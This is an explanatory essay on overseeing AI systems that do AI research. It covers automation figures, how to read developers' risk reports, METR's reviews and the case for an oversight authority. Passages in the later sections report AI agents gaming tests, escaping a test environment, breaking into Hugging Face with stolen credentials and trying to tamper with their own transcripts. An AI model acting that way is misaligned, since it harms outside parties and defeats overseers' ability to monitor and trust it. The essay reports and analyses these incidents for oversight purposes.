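# Independent oversight and record-keeping for AI systems that do AI research

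## How AI systems come to do AI research, and who checks them now

In independent oversight of AI research, people outside an AI company examine how it builds its models and whether its claims about safety are true. They need records because an examiner who arrives after an experiment has ended can study only what a person or program recorded at the time. Both oversight and record-keeping have become harder now that AI systems do much of the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. These companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable AI models, and they use some of that code to build their next ones.

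### From an idea to a finished model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training rather than from people writing them in by hand. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, first until it predicts text well and then until it answers questions and completes tasks in ways its makers reward. People improve a model by improving the training program, the data, the practice tasks and the tests.

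The research group Epoch AI broke AI research into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database of jobs and their tasks. The tasks fall into six categories, which OpenAI summarises as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used these categories to sort the jobs its researchers give to agents. An agent is a model that can run programs, read the results and take many steps without a person typing each instruction.

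AI systems contribute least at the start of work on a new model, which involves coming up with ideas and deciding which are worth trying. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and people there still set the research priorities. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tried to measure the gap in judgment between its models and its researchers. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various versions of Claude the work up to that moment, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's answer 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen poorly. At 127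 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

The next step is to turn the idea into code. At Anthropic, models now write most of this code and do much of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it joins the shared codebase. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website.

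A full training run costs too much to gamble on an untried idea, so researchers first try it in small experiments. If someone else has fixed the goal, AI systems are very good at this. Anthropic sets each new model the same exercise, which is to take code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The size of the gain depends on how much slack the starting code contains, so nobody should expect a real training run to speed up 52 times.)

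Anthropic has also let agents design the experiments. It gave them an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

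Ideas that survive go into a large training run, which someone must watch because hardware fails and a model can start to learn the wrong thing. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). They finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Longer tasks need more human help. According to OpenAI's September account, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

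Evaluation and approval come last. Staff test the trained model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and then someone decides whether to scale it up, hold it back or release it. OpenAI states that people still make those decisions.

### How one model helps to build the next

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. In its report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines it slightly differently, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field. The difference matters when someone quotes a percentage, because an agent may take over a task without making the research any faster.

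The automation feeds on itself because the finished product goes to work on its own successor:

> Model A, at work inside the company → writes code, runs experiments and watches training → Model B → people, with AI help, test and approve it → Model B, at work inside the company → does the same for Model C

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems make further improvements. Writers disagree about whether the term applies when people still take part. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet." *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) also limits the term to processes in which no human takes part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it more broadly when he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting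 to happen across the industry" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). He was describing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI while people still choose the problems and approve the results.

The company may use Model B internally before anyone outside has heard of it. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release. CSET found that frontier developers often use new models for AI research in this way, and Bodkin and colleagues give Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. They point out that rules that take effect only at public release do not cover the risks of this period. Those risks are already real. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on.

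### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Company leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is also conservative because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools.

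The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because it measures quantity and not quality. An earlier post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that AI lets people easily produce a lot of very low-value code. Its writer guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive.

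Anthropic's other estimates are smaller when they measure research more directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

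AI can help a team write eight times as much code without making its projects even twice as fast. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time and that AI makes this half eight times faster. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of its former time, a speedup of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because human code review has become the new bottleneck.

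A third Anthropic figure concerns tasks, and it rests on a scale that Epoch AI devised to rate how far AI has automated each one:

| Level | Name | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing a text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
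| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person decides and joins them up |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic began publishing its position on this scale in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at "collaborates" (level 3) or higher, so roughly two thirds was at level 3. No measured work had reached level 5.

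*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. The 26 percent figure is therefore one Claude model's rating of what another found about Claude. Epoch AI, which created the scale, calls its own ratings "quite subjective." Grading error alone would be unlikely to produce a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, provided the method stayed the same, but outsiders cannot repeat the exercise without the 15,000 tasks.

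The word "leads" also leaves the human supervisor's role mostly undefined. Bodkin and colleagues observe that someone can supervise and approve a result at level 4 without understanding it, and they found no measure of staff understanding in either company's published metrics.

OpenAI measures its use of agents in agent workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time. The number of agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold over five months of 2026, according to Ginns and colleagues, who take the figure from OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total workdays than humans before June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 for every human workday. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to this count as one that finds something, and one person can run several agents at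 a time. In OpenAI's September figures, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The 26 percent and elevenfold figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is growth in running time. They also don't answer the questions an overseer would most want answered. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise two of the questions in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*: whether automation speeds up progress in AI capabilities more than safety work, and whether people's capacity to oversee the research can keep pace. They judge that the existing data, mostly scores on standard capability tests, may not capture either.

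### Who checks the work now

The company developing the AI does most of the checking itself. A self-assessment is a developer's own judgment of how dangerous its models or practices are, and a risk report sets out that judgment and the evidence for it. In a risk report dated August 2026, Anthropic judged that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. Much of the evidence comes from automatic monitoring, because agents act far too often for people to watch. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and its live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, IT之家 reported, and about fifty of those go to a human.

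An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that examines its models, data or claims, usually by agreement and without legal powers. One example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the company's models improving at about twice their historical rate. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact confidential information before publication. It let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened. In September 2026, some weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal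 risk teams.

An oversight authority is a body outside the developer with legal power to demand records, inspect or order a stop. The developer cannot end this oversight by withdrawing an invitation. Nuclear power regulators hold such powers. When CSET held its workshop, the law had barely begun to address AI research. The first transparency mandates did not focus on automation, and public knowledge depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Ginns and colleagues propose a new government body to fill the role, with an external review panel that reports directly to it, bypassing the company's board. Whether AI research needs any such authority is disputed.

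## Reading a developer's own safety assessment

For now, an outsider who wants to know whether automated research at an AI company is dangerous has to start with the company's own risk report. Anthropic published the first one under its current rules in February 2026 and expected to publish another every three to six months. These reports contain much candid detail, but their writers work for the company whose plans depend on the conclusions, so readers have to judge how much that has influenced those conclusions.

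### The company makes every decision

A developer that assesses itself first sets the threshold, the level of capability or acceleration at which it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes two ways its models could cross the threshold for automated research. They could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or they could bring about "dramatic acceleration". This requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in its best sustained stretch, of at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the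 doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate of progress, the company fits two such years into one, and the gain becomes 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is different from making researchers twice as productive, because doubling the work does not necessarily double the progress.

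The company can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. In April it defined this threshold more clearly after readers questioned the wording, and said the edit did not significantly change the substance. The February version made a bigger change, with Semafor reporting that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Two risk reports are directly comparable only if the company used the same definition in both.

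There is no standard way to test whether a model can replace a researcher, so the developer designs its own test, choosing the questions and the people who answer them. It then interprets the results, which can mean deciding whether an alarming answer is a warning or a misunderstanding. Finally, it chooses what to publish.

A developer that assesses its own safety also bears the consequences of a bad result. Next to the threshold for automated research, Anthropic lists what it plans to do about the risk, including ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and outside review of its risk reports. These take money and staff. A bad result can also alarm investors or slow a release while competitors carry on.

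### Honest people can still produce a slanted answer

If someone knowingly hides an alarming result, an investigator can prove it by finding a message or draft that shows what the person knew. Bias is harder to find because everyone involved may be honest and each decision may look sensible on its own.

Suppose a company asks twenty employees whether a model is dangerous. Three who think it is safe tick "dangerous" by mistake, and three who think it is dangerous tick "safe" by mistake, so the total is still right. A careful manager then checks that everyone who ticked "dangerous" understood the question. This corrects the three false alarms but leaves the three mistaken "safe" answers, because nobody thought to check the reassuring answers. The company now undercounts the worried employees by three, although nobody has lied.

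Good intentions can bias an assessment in the same direction. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their influence. An employee who believes this has a public-spirited reason to hope that the models are still below the threshold, which would also serve the company's commercial interest.

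A survey that nudges people towards reassuring answers is weak evidence, whether or not its designers intended it to. Their intent matters more when choosing a remedy. Penalties may deter lying, but they do little about bias that people don't know they have, which a better-designed test can help with.

### How to read a risk report

A reader can get a long way with the following procedure:

1. **Find the claim.** Write down which models it covers, on what date, and how much risk the company says there is. "Not yet dangerous" and "very unlikely to be dangerous" are different claims.
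2. **Find the evidence that carries it.** A report may mention a dozen tests, but usually the conclusion would fall without one or two of them.
3. **Work out the lowest-risk and highest-risk answers the test allowed.** If the most reassuring answer available would still be true of a dangerous model, no result could have shown that the risk is very low.
4. **Look for what the company left out.** This might be a missing response, an unreleased model, a qualification that dropped out of the summary, or data that only the company has seen.
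5. **Compare the claim with outside evidence.** Check what the outsiders actually saw, because an "external review" can mean months with internal data or a single reading of the company's own document.

METR's work for Anthropic shows how much that access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's internal report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". METR's reviewers of automated research, whose findings come next, saw much more material.

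### The February 2026 report and its sixteen respondents

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company rated the risk from automated research "very low", the most reassuring rating it gave to any of the four dangers it considered. The claim covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and everything weaker. METR laid out the case behind the rating in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In outline, the argument runs:

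> Opus 4.6 cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic → it cannot fully automate AI research → it cannot automate research in other dangerous fields either → the risk of a catastrophe is very low

METR found gaps between these steps. It thought AI research probably would be the first dangerous field that AI automates, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this. METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without automating everything. For example, AI systems could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people choose only the overall direction. That falls short of full automation, but it could still bring the risks that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

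The argument's starting point was weaker still. Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)."

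Fifteen people chose "below 50 percent". All fifteen would have given that answer whether they privately put the chance at 1 percent or at 49 percent, so their answers give a reader no way to distinguish the two cases. The likelihood ratio between the cases is 1, which means that a reader who thought them equally likely before seeing the results should still think so afterwards.

More respondents would not solve this problem. The fifteen colleagues were all estimating the probability of the same event, so multiplying their answers together would not give its probability. The product, about one in 44,000 if each answer is 0.49, is the chance of fifteen separate events all happening.

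METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1 percent", or letting people enter any percentage they liked. The table compares the results:

| What the respondent really believes | Anthropic's options | With "below 1 percent" added | Any percentage allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | Below 50 | Below 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | Below 50 | Below 50 | 10 |
| 49 percent | Below 50 | Below 50 | 49 |

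The extra option would let a company show that its staff thought the risk was tiny, but only the free choice would distinguish a worrying 10 percent risk from an alarming 49 percent.

Some of those fifteen answers were also revisions, since five of the 16 respondents had initially chosen something higher than "below 50 percent". Anthropic contacted them again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection about what the model could do. That may well be right, but the original answers are still informative. If nearly everyone had believed the chance was about 1 percent, it would be odd for almost a third to pick a higher option, unless the question had confused them.

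METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of these exchanges. It rated the problem minor.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, so it prepared two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction.

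The wording of the survey may have affected the answers too. Anthropic told respondents at the start that it would use the results to rule its next safety level in or out. The table containing the crucial question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor people towards underrating the model. METR was more concerned about the survey method itself, because its own randomised trials with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

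An ordinary reader of the risk report could not have found most of this. Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers in the system card for Opus 4.6 (the document it publishes with a new model), but METR got the survey questions through private correspondence. The questionnaire is the first thing to ask for when a company bases its case on a survey.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it did not think Anthropic had shown this. It said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because it had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

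But evidence from public use takes months to accumulate. METR began the review in March and sent Anthropic the final versions on April 27. Neither Anthropic's February assessment nor the review applied to the company's stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a company uses a model only internally, there will be no public use to supply the missing evidence.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

That problem had arisen by August. In its next risk report, Anthropic described an internal model called "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company did not plan to release the model. It also reported signs that automated research was speeding up.

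In the public version of its report, Anthropic described the speedup as real, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR saw a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

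METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. An acceleration factor is the current pace of progress divided by the pace in an earlier period, so 1.97 means progress is almost exactly twice as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. If the true figure were equally likely to be above or below 1.97, the chance that it was over 2 would be only slightly less than half, unless the margin of error were tiny. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance somewhat. Even so, a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" will probably assume the figure was well below 2. Anthropic's public statement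 matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

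METR had much better access this time than in the spring. Anthropic gave it extensive internal data for the acceleration study METR was running at the same time. The public had far less information. When the August report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his post *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not.

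### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the published acceleration study with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was giving her own opinion, and she had neither taken part in the study nor seen the unredacted version. METR had found that progress was running at about twice its former rate, and it thought AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing speedup.

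The second part of her case fits the policy's wording well. Anthropic requires only that automation be a "plausible" explanation for much of the doubling, not a proven one. METR's judgment meets that standard, although Anthropic redacted the reasons for it and Cotra had to take them on trust.

The rate of progress is harder to judge. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires double the *fastest* pace it sustained before AI contributed significantly. If the company's average pace in the earlier period was 1 and its fastest sustained pace was 1.2, a recent pace of 2 would be double the average but short of the 2.4 that the policy requires. METR's comparison could also understate the acceleration, because AI may already have been giving researchers significant help by 2025, which would make the earlier pace too high to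 serve as a baseline.

In August, Anthropic held that it had not reached a doubling. In early November, as Cotra noted, it stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company files an S-1 in the United States before selling shares to the public, and it can face lawsuits if the document misleads investors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him, from an Associated Press report, as writing that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

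Anthropic will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. Cotra can argue that the models have crossed it, and METR can call that plausible, but the wording leaves the decision to Anthropic.

### Incidents that companies report themselves

Developers also assess their own past incidents, and they may not publish a report. On September 4, 2026, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective revealed that AI agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents came from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that they had used the wiki as a message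 board to share tips on cheating in tests the company was giving them.

The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident". It explained that it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that the models behaved in ways their makers did not intend, and considered it similar to behaviour it had disclosed before, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* recounts. In July, OpenAI agents had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI treated that as a conventional security incident because it affected the security of both companies, and said it had investigated at once and disclosed it the following day.

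OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, testing and deployment. It conceded that it needed to expand its own disclosure practices and promised to publish a framework within weeks. But CTech noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known about the agents' behaviour, or why it had waited for the outside report before discussing it.

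OpenAI chose whether to classify the incident as a security breach or as odd model behaviour, and that choice determined whether the public heard about it within a day. Its account may be entirely sincere, since the distinction existed before this incident and companies do see a lot of odd model behaviour. But OpenAI was also the company that would be embarrassed, which could bias its choice even without bad intent.

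The procedure for reading a risk report offers little help here, because a reader cannot search a document for an event that nobody has mentioned. Outsiders had something to find because the wiki's edit history survived on a site that OpenAI did not run. A few days later, Fortune reported that the researchers had identified more websites where agents, apparently also OpenAI's, had acted without permission. If the agents had left their messages only on OpenAI's systems, the Nightingale Collective would have had no pages to rebuild.

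### What developers know that outsiders don't

Self-assessments are still useful despite these problems, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Even outside evaluators depend on what developers choose to share. When METR assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days.

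Outsiders can also be too reassuring. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR published its study, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That was closer than Greenblatt's prediction to METR's eventual estimate of about two times.

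Companies do not always assess themselves leniently. In an August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind after reading this one, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to.

The most important point in Anthropic's favour is that it invited METR's scrutiny. METR could criticise the February survey because Anthropic had handed over the questions, and it could calculate the figure of 1.97 because Anthropic had shown it the private report. A company that wanted only a flattering verdict would have had little reason to do either. Still, such openness depends on the company's consent. Anthropic kept the right to veto publication of METR's February review, though it did not use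 it.

Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. Those third parties, rather than the companies themselves, would decide which companies have to make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough.

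## Deciding whether an outside authority is needed

A company can believe that third parties should govern frontier developers and still turn an evaluator away. It could not turn away an oversight authority, but the legal powers of such a body have costs, so supporters have to show that evaluators who come by invitation are not enough. Their argument rests on four premises:

- If automated research goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
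- Work done inside the company gives customers, investors and journalists little to notice.
- Competition punishes a company that slows down to be careful.
- Automation may outrun the staff who would notice trouble.

### Harm to people outside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models escaped from OpenAI's test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to get at the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own work.

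So a model can do harm outside the company without going on sale. That alone doesn't show that an inspector is needed, because a victim can sue, and OpenAI had its own reasons to respond. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Lawsuits stop deterring a company when the damage would be more than it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a project with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If the project would earn it $50 billion, the company has a financial reason to go ahead, even though the expected damage is four times the gain. The premise is therefore strong for disasters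 too large for any company to cover, but much weaker for the incidents that have happened so far.

### Signs that outsiders can see

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded from it in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of AI research automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." They warned that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. The indicators they most want to track include how a company divides its research spending between staff and computing, how often people review the AI's work, and how far the best internal model is ahead of the public one, and only the company has these figures.

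Commercial pressure may not lead companies to release models capable of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025. Ten mentioned that developers need revenue and investors, which pushes them to release models. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it. But of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only four expected a public release. Anthropic's decision to keep "Model 2" internal fits what that half expected.

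Companies have also published much more since the workshop, including Anthropic's 26 percent figure and OpenAI's agent workdays. The releases are less patchy now, but each company still picks its own measure and can stop publishing it.

Better data would leave some of the argument unsettled. Some workshop participants expected automation to compound, with each automated task speeding up the next. Others expected progress to fade, to stall on tasks that AI can't do, or to keep creating new kinds of work for people. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the first group can call it the start of explosive progress, while a sceptic can reply that AI is using up the easy tasks and will soon stall. Records would let an overseer check who approved an experiment or how fast a model improved, but they might not show which forecast is right.

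### Why companies race when they would rather not

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic fears that the least careful developers would gain from a one-sided pause, and in June 2026 it called for a global system that would let developers verify that their rivals had slowed down. In September, the same month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

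A simple game with invented numbers explains how people can hold that view and carry on. The table gives one company's payoff, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, the company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

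Suppose an authority can fine any company that races. If the fine is F and the chance of getting caught is p, a company that races pays pF in fines on average, and racing stops being worthwhile once pF is greater than 1. A fine of 2 works only if the authority catches more than half of the offenders, while a fine of 10 works if it catches more than one in ten. An authority that can't see inside the companies would need huge fines. An outside evaluator with no power to punish leaves the payoffs as they are, unless its findings make the company lose customers or investors.

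Real companies have more freedom to slow down than this argument assumes. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz argues that developers invest so little in safety that shifting resources into it would serve their own interests. Companies also have a motive to blame competition, since it excuses them for carrying on. Still, a short pause after an embarrassing breach is much easier than holding back for a year. A national authority would also leave foreign rivals free to race, so pressure from competition justifies creating one only to the extent that its power, or an agreement between governments, covers the main competitors.

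### Staff who can't keep up

Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce less material that people can read, and to leave less time for reading it. Chan, Winter and colleagues add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that staff who take little part in the research may lose the expertise needed to find its faults. Senior people at the companies share this worry, as the paper's many co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

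The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence for the premise, though one case can't establish a trend. Chan and colleagues write that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI's staff connected it to the agents.

If a developer's own researchers can't follow the work, a visiting official will probably understand even less of it. But the official could require the company to show that its staff understand a piece of research before they build on it. This premise therefore supports giving officials the power to set conditions more strongly than the power to inspect files.

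### The July 2026 open letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted it the next day, when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Pachocki, Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

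The signatories warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, while competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) does not ask anyone to slow down yet or call for an outside inspector, so citing it as a call for an oversight authority reads too much into it. The signatories' comments, preserved in akrolsmir's copy of the letter, differ on regulation. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture (an industry gaining control of its regulator) and was wary of how any government might use the technology.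 His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny.

The letter is also a poor guide to what most employees think. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's people had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Its weight comes from the seniority of the people who signed, many of whom could lose money if development slowed. (A leading company might also gain from limits that stopped its rivals catching up.)

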